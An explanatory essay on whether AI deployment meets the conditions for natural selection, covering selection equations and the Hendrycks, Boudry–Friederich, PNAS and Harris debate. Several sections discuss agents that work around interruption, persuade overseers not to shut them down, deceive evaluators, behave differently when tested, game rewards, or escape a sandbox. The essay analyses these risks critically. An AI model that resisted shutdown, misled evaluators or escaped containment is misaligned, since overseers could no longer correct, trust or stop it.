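# How AI deployment practices supply variation, heredity and differential persistence

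## What selection requires and how its strength and speed are measured

Natural selection occurs when some members of a population leave more descendants than others because of their traits, making those traits more common. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings. Its logic is not limited to living things, and students of culture have long applied it to customs and tools. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems also meet the conditions for it. Whether they do in a particular case depends on facts of deployment, such as what people copy, how much the copies differ and how soon people copy again. Biologists have exact terms for these kinds of facts and a few short equations that connect them.

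### What people copy or keep

An AI system in use has several parts, and people copy them separately. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly or alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller set of examples. A model made this way from published weights is called a fork. A prompt is a written instruction that the model receives before the user's request. People paste prompts from one place to another and edit them along the way. A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it act as an agent and carry out tasks with many steps. Some agents also have a memory file, which holds notes from one session for use in later ones. People usually don't copy this file, but its entries are either kept or removed.

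These parts change at different paces, and one can easily change without the others. For example, ten thousand people may run the same weights with ten thousand different prompts. A claim that "AI systems evolve" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being copied.

### Lewontin's conditions and their repair

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. The members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in what they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold. Lewontin specified no mechanism for heredity, so a population would evolve whether the correlation came about through genes or through culture. He also did not require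 a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster than the other. Because the principles are this general, it is legitimate to ask whether they apply to software.

Selection produces change only when variation, heredity and differential fitness are all present. Suppose a company serves one model from ten thousand machines, all running the same weights and the same prompt. If it shuts down the idle copies and duplicates the busy ones, nothing changes, because there was no variation among them. Heredity is missing when a developer runs an agent a hundred times on the same task and singles out the best run, but starts the next hundred from the original weights and prompt, with nothing saved from the winner. The runs differ because a model's choice of words is partly random, but those on the hundredth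 day will be no better than those on the first. Differential fitness is missing when a firm writes a separate prompt for each of twenty clients and renews all twenty every year under contract. The prompts differ and resemble their own earlier versions, but none ever displaces another.

Lewontin's wording needs two corrections. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring in this generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage by then. A harder problem is that a trait can be associated with reproductive success by accident. Suppose one fork gets the most downloads because it comes first in an alphabetical list, and it also happens to be unusually polite. Its descendants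 inherit its politeness and it leaves the most copies, but not because it is polite. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal clause. In his version, a trait evolves by natural selection when it varies, when it covaries with the number of offspring partly because it affects that number, and when offspring inherit it without a directional bias.

He does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on changes that somebody makes on purpose, though it then explains less of the outcome. He also does not distinguish between natural and artificial selection, so the same conditions apply whether people set the criterion (breeder selection) or whatever spreads in an open environment becomes common without anyone choosing it (ecosystem selection).

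Since the conditions apply to anything that varies and reproduces, selection can act on several kinds of thing at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin's example is a gene in house mice. A male with one copy passes it on in about 85% of his effective sperm, so the gene spreads fast among sperm. Males with two copies are sterile. Mice live in small groups, and occasionally all the males in a group are sterile, so the group dies out and its copies of the gene are lost. Similarly, wording that stops an agent from deleting a memory entry would help that entry outlast the others, but if it also made the agent worse at its work, users might stop using the agent, and the entry would be lost too.

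### The Price equation

The conditions settle whether selection can happen. For how much happens, the most general tool is an equation that bears the name of the geneticist George Price. Let z be any trait that one can put a number on, say the average length of a model's answers, and let z̄ be its mean in the population. Let w be relative fitness, the number of copies a variant leaves divided by the average number. From one generation to the next the mean then changes by

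Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the change in the mean of z in two steps. The first multiplies each variant's share of the population by its w, which gives the shares after selection but before copying changes any variant. The mean of z under these new shares, minus the old mean, is the covariance of w and z. The second step accounts for differences between descendants and their parents. Each variant's descendants differ from it by an average of Δz, and the mean of these differences, weighted by how many descendants each variant leaves, is E_w(Δz). The total change is the sum of the covariance and E_w(Δz).

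The first term, the selection term, is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second, the transmission term, covers any change in the trait between parent and descendant. For instance, people may prefer to copy long prompts but tend to trim them, so prompts can stay the same length despite the preference. Godfrey-Smith takes a numerical example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals have trait values of 2, 1.67 or 1.33, four at each value. Two of the highest leave two offspring each, two of the lowest leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Heritability is high, at 0.74, but some offspring come out a step lower than their parents, and the new generation has the same distribution of trait values as the old. The selection term is about +0.11 and the transmission term about −0.11.

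For organisms, the transmission term is often small because mutations are mostly small. It may be large for AI. Harris expects advanced AI systems to design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation, and such a large, directed change could outweigh the effect of selection in the same round.

The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so it predicts nothing until someone has measured both of its terms.

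### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula that does predict, at the cost of an assumption. Suppose there is no bias in transmission, and descendants on average keep a fixed share of their parent's difference from the mean. That share is the heritability, and its usual symbol is h² (the square is a relic of notation, and nobody has to square anything). The transmission term then equals −(1 − h²) times the selection term, and the whole change comes to

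R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the trait's mean among the variants that go on to the next round and its mean among all variants before selection. Expressed in standard deviations of the trait, S measures the strength of selection. R is the response, the change in the trait's mean one generation later.

If the survivors of a round average 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean and heritability is 0.25, then R = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the mean shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation per generation. In Price's terms, selection raised the mean by 0.8 and imperfect transmission lowered it by 0.6. Discarding the lower half of a normally distributed trait is enough to give a selection strength of almost exactly 0.8, while keeping only the top tenth gives about 1.75.

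The formula is an approximation, and some of its failures matter for software. Heritability has to hold among the variants that actually leave descendants. Godfrey-Smith constructs a population of six in which tall parents tend to have more and taller offspring, yet average height does not change. Two of the three tall parents have a single tall offspring each, but the third has seven offspring, three of them short. Something similar happens when a team copies the agent at the top of a leaderboard. Extreme scores owe more to luck than middling ones do, and that luck isn't copied with the agent's files.

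When variants differ in kind rather than degree, a ratio is a better measure of selection's strength than standard deviations. Lewontin describes evening primroses in which one type of pollen has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over its rival. The inferior type's frequency falls by that factor every generation, as p_t = p_0 × 2.7^(−t), so it becomes ten times rarer in only 2.3 generations. The same formula would apply to two prompts if one were pasted 2.7 times as often as the other.

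Whichever unit is used, the strength of selection depends on the environment as well as the variant. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on RNA molecules that replicate in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical inhibitor, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

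### Speed, and why it runs out

R is a shift per generation, so the pace in calendar time depends on the generation time, the interval from one round of copying and selection to the next. Hendrycks likewise stresses that for AI the number of generations matters, rather than the years they take. In the example above, the mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations a year with one generation a year and, on paper, by 73 with one generation a day.

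No population has members 73 standard deviations above its mean. The breeder's equation can produce such a figure because it leaves out the fact that selection uses up the variation it works on. Harris uses the Price equation to derive a version of a theorem by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. In this version, without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so it can never fall. As fitter variants take over, the variance shrinks, and mean fitness stops rising when the fittest type initially present has replaced all the others.

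A rough calculation shows how soon selection would exhaust a fixed stock of variants. If a hundred variants follow a bell curve and heritability is 0.25, the best of them, counting only heritable advantage, will be about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. At 0.2 standard deviations per round, selection would reach that level in six or seven rounds, or somewhat later in practice because progress slows as variants drop out. A company that selected daily among a fixed stock of a hundred prompts would have little left to gain after a few weeks. After that, progress is limited by the supply of new variants, and daily selection does nothing unless people or programs write new prompts as fast as selection discards the old ones.

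Selection can also act on differences in generation time. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types leave the same number of offspring, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41, so after ten days the ratio of A to B has grown 32-fold. Similarly, a prompt that people pass on the same afternoon would spread faster than an equally popular one that they pass on a week later.

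### Exact copying is not heritability

Software files can be copied exactly, but this does not mean that heritability in software is always 1. Heritability is the share of a parent's difference from the average that its descendants keep. In a population of identical copies, no member differs from the average, so selection has nothing to act on.

Even where variants do differ, copying a file exactly may not copy its behaviour exactly. The agent in the earlier example started every run from the same files, and the differences between its runs came from chance, so their heritability was zero. The same weights can also produce curt replies under one company's prompt and chatty replies under another's. If curtness made the first company's assistant popular, and others then copied the weights without the prompt, the copies would lose much of the curtness. Measuring heritability therefore requires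 measuring how much of the behaviour carries over to the descendants in the conditions where they will run.

Selection can also work with inexact copies. According to Godfrey-Smith, descendants need only be more like their own parent than like a randomly chosen member of the parent generation. A prompt that every user rewords a little can easily pass that test. Lewontin ranks biological units by heritability, which is highest where a unit passes on an unchanged set of information, as gametes and cell organelles do, and lower where sexual reproduction reshuffles it. A duplicated set of weights belongs at the high end of his scale, and a fork made by merging two models is closer to the low end.

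### Correlated response

Traits come in bundles, and selection on one drags others along. If selection acts on trait X, the mean of another trait Y changes by

CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

where i is the strength of selection on X in standard deviations, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the correlation between the heritable parts of the two traits, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. Breeders know the effect well. Godfrey-Smith gives its bare logic: X helps its bearers reproduce, Z does nothing at all, but individuals with more X also have more Z. If both are heritable, both increase. He would not call this natural selection on Z, since Z caused none of the difference in offspring. The population has more Z all the same.

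Self-preservation can therefore increase in AI systems without anyone selecting for it. Suppose a developer keeps the agents that finish the most tasks, with i = 0.8 as before, and never looks at how they respond to interruption. Suppose also that agents which finish more tasks tend to work around attempts to interrupt them, that both heritabilities are 0.25, and that r is 0.5. The tendency to work around interruptions then rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations per generation, half as fast as task completion. After ten generations, if the variation and the correlation last, it has risen by one standard deviation. About 16% of agents would then show the tendency as strongly as only about 2% did originally.

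These numbers are invented, and the result depends on r, which someone would have to measure. r could just as well be negative. If agents that accept interruption gracefully also finish more tasks, the same selection makes the population easier to stop. There is reason to expect sizeable correlations, positive or negative, because anyone who copies a set of weights copies all of it. Copying does not reshuffle traits, as sexual reproduction does over many generations, so the useful trait stays with the others in the same weights. When only a few lineages compete, even a chance association between two traits can spread widely.

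Self-preserving behaviour may therefore become more common because it keeps the systems that show it in use, which makes them self-preserving variants in the strict sense. It may also spread because it occurs alongside another trait that keeps them in use. A developer can break that association by training the behaviour out separately, but if the behaviour itself keeps systems in use, selection favours it again in every round.

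### Persistence without copying

Many changes to AI systems involve no copying, such as when a company retires a model, an agent deletes a note, or a user uninstalls an assistant. The survivors may differ systematically from the original population, but is this selection?

Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which some individuals die of disease and the more resistant type becomes more common, though none reproduce. He treats such culling as a fragment of natural selection and thinks the exact border is hardly worth arguing over. Others give survival a larger role. As Zhang and Li (2025) summarise in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard would define fitness by how long lineages persist, so that clonal plants and communities of many species can count as evolving. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle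 has used selection by survival to defend the Gaia hypothesis, on which life and its environment form one system whose behaviour is generally good for life. There is only one biosphere and it has no offspring, so if selection shaped it at all, it must have done so through survival. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, are sympathetic to the Gaia hypothesis but find the bare principle almost tautological: things that survive have properties that enable them to survive. They think it explains something only when the surviving things also change.

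Persistence alone can only filter. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares it to a cylinder with a series of ever finer sieves. When mixed beads are poured in at the top, the smallest come out at the bottom. The last sieve alone would have given the same result, so the process only looks like a long history of refinement, and no bead has become any smaller. Similarly, if a company launches twelve models and retires eleven over three years, the survivor is the best of the twelve but no better than it was at launch.

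Arthur's arithmetic shows how much faster a search is when it keeps partial successes. The example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, tried at one guess a second. If all the letters must be right at once, the expected wait is 26^23 seconds, or about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning, the wait is about ten minutes, even when the letters must be found in a fixed order. Adding searchers does not make up for losing partial successes. Without keeping correct letters, a billion searchers making a billion guesses each can expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters.

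Zhang and Li argue that explaining where complex new traits come from requires reproduction that forms lineages of parents and offspring. They grant that things which merely persist can undergo a weak form of selection, enough to explain why some traits are more common than others. They limit their argument to biology and leave cultural evolution open. Arthur argues that adaptations don't need reproduction, and his counterexample is the lock, a single object that nobody copies. He instead requires that the object's features vary over time, that some states last longer than others, and that variation stay below an error threshold, the rate at which the search loses correct letters so often that it does no better than random.

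Arthur's version is more useful for AI systems because it correctly distinguishes persistence among finished, unchanging things, which builds nothing, from persistence among the parts of something that keeps changing, which can build a good deal. An agent that keeps adding notes to its memory, dropping some and retaining others, may be a changing thing of this kind. Whether it is one in practice is less clear, because the lock has a fixed target and always retains each correct letter, whereas the value of a note is seldom so obvious.

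### Four readings

Four readings are enough to compare one deployment practice with another.

| Reading | What it records | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How far the variants that people keep or copy differ from the average before selection | Standard deviations of the trait, or a ratio of copies for variants that differ in kind |
| Speed | Generation time, together with the supply of new variants | Hours, days, months or years per round |
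| Heritability | The share of a parent's difference from the average that descendants keep | 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
| Traits favoured | Which traits go with staying in use or leaving copies, and whether they cause it or merely accompany it | A description, with any sign of self-preserving or self-spreading variants |

Self-spreading variants, the counterpart of self-preserving ones, behave in ways that make a person or program more likely to copy them. Neither term implies intention or awareness. Where a practice involves no copying, heritability in the strict sense does not apply. The nearest equivalent is how much of an entry or state carries over from one period to the next.

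Each reading is measured, estimated or unknown. It is measured if somebody has recorded the quantity itself, in a real deployment or in an experiment on the same kind of thing. It is estimated if somebody has derived it from other recorded figures and an assumption, such as by inferring strength from the fraction of variants discarded and an assumed bell curve. Generation time can often be worked out from a list of release dates alone. Strength is harder to get because it requires data on both the variants that won and those that lost, and developers have little reason to publish data on the losing variants. Heritability is the hardest, because someone has to measure the same behaviour in parents and their descendants, across enough pairs to fit a line.

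## Does it matter that people decide which AI systems are copied?

People still make most of the decisions about which AI systems to copy, and those decisions count as selection because Lewontin's conditions apply whoever does the selecting. The dispute is over which traits these decisions favour. One side expects selfish and evasive systems, because competition leaves people little real choice. The other expects something closer to the domestication of dogs, which people bred for traits they wanted.

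### What competition rewards

Hendrycks accepts that people build AI systems and choose among them, but he thinks that competing firms and states will end up making much the same choices. He expects them to favor agents with looser side-constraints, which are the limits a user attaches to an agent's goal. For example, two companies might give their agents the same task, but one adds "don't break the law" and the other something closer to "don't get caught". The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a little more. It may rarely use the extra options, but it does better whenever they help. Companies with weaker designs then copy the stronger ones, so lawless agents can spread even if nobody wants them.

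Oversight weakens in a similar way. Managers check an agent's work closely at first, but after months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They set vaguer goals and hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. An agent that keeps running gets more done than one that somebody has switched off. Hendrycks therefore expects success to go to self-preserving agents, which persuade their overseers never to deactivate them or become so entangled in power grids, financial systems or people's private lives that switching them off would be disruptive. A conscientious developer could not prevent this alone, because less scrupulous systems would outcompete its own.

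He presents the story as speculative, and its weak point is that extra options are an advantage only if nobody reacts to an agent's having them. Customers may avoid a supplier whose agents have a reputation for cheating, and a court may fine the supplier more than it gained. Whether loose constraints are an advantage on balance depends on the market, not just on whether there is competition.

### The case for domestication

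In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. To show that natural selection will act on AI, he needs only the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. His reasons for expecting selfishness, however, come from evolution in the wild, where nobody chose which animals reproduced. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it has little importance there, but reply that it matters a great deal for predicting traits.

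Dogs are their main example. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks humans, or at least keep it from breeding. Dog breeding therefore involves variation, heredity and differential fitness, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it today. A company decided to build and release both GPT-4 and GPT-5; GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 as its offspring. If developers also discard systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits lower a system's fitness.

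Boudry and Friederich claim that under breeder selection the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich use older technologies to argue that breeders can get what they want in a competitive market. Airlines compete on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once predicted that competition would wear down reactor safety. The two philosophers admit that AI differs in two ways. Regulators can work through a short list of possible failures for a reactor, but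 AI can do harm in too many ways for that. Engineers also understand deep-learning systems far less well than they understand aeroplanes. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage.

The aviation example supports a narrower conclusion than the philosophers draw from it. Plane crashes kill the airline's own customers and are widely reported, so the market selects well for safety. When an agent benefits its owner by quietly misleading someone else, the owner doesn't suffer the harm and may not learn of it. Regulation and liability can compensate for this, and both contributed to safety in the cases the philosophers cite, but selection then depends on the law instead of the market, and it works only if regulators or courts can detect the harm.

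### Degrees of Darwinism

The argument so far treats selection as either blind or guided. Boudry and Friederich use a more fine-grained framework from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully parents copy themselves. Others are how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether a small change in design usually makes a small difference to success) and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Paradigm cases of natural selection score high on all of these. Slime moulds, growing empires and most computer viruses meet some of the conditions but are marginal cases. The viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without any source of new variation.

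AI development departs from the paradigm in several ways. Its changes are often large redesigns, whereas organisms change mostly in small steps. Its lineages are tangled, because developers borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier products. According to Boudry and Friederich, the most important departure is that intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers modify systems with a result in mind, and people then choose which of the modified systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice more consequential than the engineers' aims, because an intelligent selector can steer even random variation toward the result it wants.

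They conclude from the tangled lineages that natural selection "loses traction" on AI, but this seems premature. Bacteria also borrow genes from unrelated lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on later work in this debate, compares this to AI systems that could find and incorporate code they need. Borrowing blurs the ancestry of whole systems, but selection can still act on the borrowed gene, prompt or block of code, because each has its own lineage.

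The dimension of direction withstands scrutiny better, and it leads to the philosophers' one large concession. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral" like escaped livestock. Blind selection could then produce systems that resist being switched off, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. But they add that systems intelligent enough to escape might also plan their own successors, in which case selection would again be guided, though no longer by people.

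### Milk yield and cognitive ability

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels entered the dispute with a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines the term as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply that quotes the paper extensively, that this division matches the one between domestic and feral. The paper's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared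 there without anyone choosing among the programs, and other parasites then appeared that exploited the first ones.

The three authors find the comparison with breeding less reassuring than the philosophers do. People bred livestock and crops for milk yield, coat colour or cob size, none of which affects the breeder's control over the animal or plant. But people will breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that let them control livestock.

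This argument about correlated response depends on r, the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits. For milk yield and escaping from farms, r is presumably close to zero. Nobody on either side has measured r for usefulness and resistance to control in AI agents, but it could be well above zero, because planning ahead, understanding people and getting round obstacles help an agent both do a job and evade a supervisor.

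Boudry replies that ability does not bring a wish to escape. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are as easy to switch off as ever. He thinks self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess does show that strong optimisation in a narrow task need not produce a drive to dominate. But it is poor evidence about general agents, because nothing a program learns about chess would help it to stay installed. The objection about cognitive ability also does not depend on a wish to escape. As the gap in ability closes, a bad disposition becomes harder to notice and correct, whatever its origin.

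### A thousand breeders

The PNAS paper also says that the philosophers assume a central breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, customers and competitors can easily copy and modify them, and all do some of the selecting. The paper says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A firm may select for docility, then a platform for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters. Later selection can bring back traits that the firm removed.

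Boudry answers that domestication always worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices. Because breeders want different things, many breeders are less likely than a single one to push every lineage towards the same selfish type. If a company tunes an AI system to be addictive, the system does harm as a cigarette does, and the company's pursuit of profit explains that harm without any need to call the system selfish.

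He is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind, but his argument from diversity works only for preferences that differ, and some are shared. People can choose only among the models and prompts that have reached them, whatever their tastes. Anything that helps a variant reach people therefore gives it an advantage with all of them, while their other preferences partly cancel out. Self-spreading variants could become common even if someone deliberately chose to make every copy. The size of the advantage will depend on the practice, and it should be greater for prompts that pass from person to person than for models that a company picks after a formal trial.

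The two camps are closer on the ecosystem scenario. The PNAS paper warns that imperfect control of an evolving population selects for whatever evades the control, as widespread use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the authors' institutes, they conclude that central human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be absolute and complete. Boudry accepts the warning, supports a ban on self-replicating agents, and even expects some systems to go feral one day through accident or malice. He does not expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses and their hunters have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he also agrees with the PNAS paper that the usual debate focuses too much on the moment when AI reaches human-level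 intelligence.

### Judging by outward behaviour

Boudry condensed his case into a letter, which PNAS published with a reply in July 2026. In the letter, he called the authors' assessment of how near the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the more complex an AI system becomes, the more its evaluators have to judge it by its "phenotype", its outward behaviour, because they cannot infer its behaviour from its internal workings. Such tests tend to miss rare catastrophic failures.

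Suppose a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks and its developer tests it on 1,000. The test has about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Developers choosing among a hundred such systems would catch the fault in about one and would keep or discard the other ninety-nine on other grounds. Selection against a fault this rare is therefore very weak. If the fault tends to accompany something useful, such as persistence at a hard task, selection for the useful trait makes the fault more common.

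Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that until recently all breeders worked this way. For thousands of years they judged dogs by outward traits without knowing about genetics, and only modern methods such as gene editing let them change genes directly. That is true, but his earlier paper with Friederich notes that breeders who selected by outward traits occasionally activated a dormant gene and produced a poisonous potato. Such a potato is poisonous whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas an AI system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, in which case testing it more often does not help.

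Boudry and Friederich had already considered a system that understands how people select it and hides its motives. They object that an agent that hides selfish motives must already have them, so the argument assumes what it set out to explain. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if deceit built up over many generations without developers countering it at any stage. The first objection answers the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but selection can act on variation from any source. Boudry names one such source when he says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. Even if the deception is only imitation, it can become more common if it affects which models people keep.

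The reply also appeals to precaution and to recent tests in which models copied themselves. Those tests show that models can copy themselves, but that ability alone does not amount to selection. In a comment below Boudry's essay, one reader cites the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The reader calls their behaviour functional replication. By the same account, the agents worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Selection cannot accumulate changes across copies that soon vanish and leave no modified descendants.

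### Does a deployed model have a stake?

Boudry's later answer goes beyond testing. He says that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't understand the deception, but the genes behind the pattern become more common because the deception works. According to Boudry, once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone, so its apparent deceit has no interest behind it.

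He finds support in an essay on AI and evolution by the engineer Eric Drexler, who reached similar views independently. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". A developer keeps a training method that works but discards the old models it produced. Drexler adds that a modern AI "system" may consist of dozens of specialised models, which a program starts for a brief task and then shuts down. Such a system contains no lasting individual in which selection could produce an instinct for self-preservation.

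Drexler's point helps correct any picture of AI systems as animals. It identifies what selection acts on, but it does not show that selection is harmless. If developers keep the training procedures whose models please evaluators, they will also keep procedures whose models please evaluators by misleading them. This can happen even though every individual model is disposable, just as genes persist although the bodies that carry them die.

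Boudry's claim that the loop is missing is also hard to reconcile with his own earlier argument. In the first reply he wrote that deception lowers an AI system's fitness, because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. If so, propagation does depend on how a model behaves in use, and the loop exists. It is slow and runs through people from one version to the next, as every loop in breeding does. Developers can respond only to deception they detect. Boudry's argument implies that a model caught misleading people loses descendants, but he does not say what happens to one that misleads them undetected.

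### Harris's tree of designs

A mathematical model by Harris describes AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which successors to run. It therefore includes both the variation that one side worries about and the human control that the other side finds reassuring.

The model represents the possible designs as an infinite tree. Each node is a program, and each branch leads to a program that its parent might design, with probability Q. No line of descent returns to an earlier node, since the number of programs that would fit on a one-terabyte disk has about 2.4 trillion digits and designing the same one twice is practically impossible. People have no control over Q, but they do control fitness, f, which is the amount of computing resources they give each program's descendants. In every generation, the model multiplies each program's quantity by its f and divides the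 result among its possible successors according to Q.

A program's own fitness says little about its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs poor successors, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1.5, as do all its descendants. One unit of A becomes 3 units after one generation and stays there. One unit of B becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, so B's lineage is ahead by the third generation, and by the tenth it is about 19 times as large. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

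g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is its average growth factor per generation over the long run. It equals 1 for A and 1.5 for B. No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. When every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent has dropped below the original program's shrinks towards a zero share of the population, however well it is doing at the moment.

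None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. If each program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can sink to zero. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, under which each program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and makes only copies of itself. Good designs then survive even if their other descendants are bad. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness converges to f*, the highest value that the process can reach or approach.

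To see why, suppose f* is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 multiply, as a group, by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs at or below 1.9 grow more slowly. Unlocked programs above 1.9 multiply by at most 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring join the locked group, so they add an average of at most 1.8 offspring each to the rest of the population. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 2.

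### When deception pays

In the model so far, the population approaches the maximum of whatever people reward. Harris then splits fitness into two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from misleading the people who evaluate the system. He assumes that the two vary independently and that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. The highest possible fitness is then the best reachable f_C plus the best reachable f_D. Neither part can exceed its own maximum on average, so average fitness can approach the highest total only if both parts approach their maximums. Evolution in this model therefore maximises deception as well as capability.

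Suppose capability can add up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable honest program then has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one can have a fitness of 12. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, or about 38 over twenty generations. In this model, people allocate all the computing power and would prefer honest systems. Human control over reproduction is therefore not enough to ensure docility, because people also have to be able to tell docile systems from those that only seem docile.

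The same mathematics can support Boudry's position. If evaluators catch and punish every kind of deception, f_D is highest for a program that does not deceive, and selection produces honesty. But the population converges on the best strategy it can reach, so even if deception usually left a system without descendants, selection would still produce it if evaluators reliably missed one kind and some lineage found it.

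Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, but not the pressure to exploit flaws in the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Rare disasters would also remain a problem. If one bad program can cause unlimited harm, expected utility can collapse even when almost the whole population is close to the best fitness. This gives some formal support to the worry about failures that tests miss.

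The model's programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to what people do. They also cannot merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, which excludes the tangled lineages that Boudry and Friederich consider typical of technology. The model assumes that capability and deception are independent and add together. Its results hold in the limit of many generations, so they don't show whether ten or ten thousand would be enough. Companies release major AI models too rarely for such a limit to mean much, but an automated loop that rewrites prompts might go through many generations in a week.

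### What to look for in deployment

The positions lead to different predictions. If Hendrycks is right, we would expect agents with looser constraints to take users from stricter ones, especially where competition is fierce, and firms to gradually drop human checks. Boudry and Friederich would expect traits to follow what developers, buyers and regulators want, and misbehaving systems to become less widely used each time they are exposed. The PNAS paper implies that docility would weaken as models pass to downstream users who select for other traits, and that new variants would get past each new filter.

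Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who finds that successive models score better on tests of alignment, that is, of whether they behave as their developers intend. This evidence fits more than one of these views, because domestication and selection for passing tests should both produce it. Telling the two apart would require comparing models' behaviour on the tests with behaviour that the tests don't cover. Breeding is working if both improve, but if only the scores improve, selection is favouring models that merely appear aligned. By Harris's reasoning, the gap should be widest where human approval decides what people copy, so the obvious place to look for it is flattery in models that developers train on user approval.

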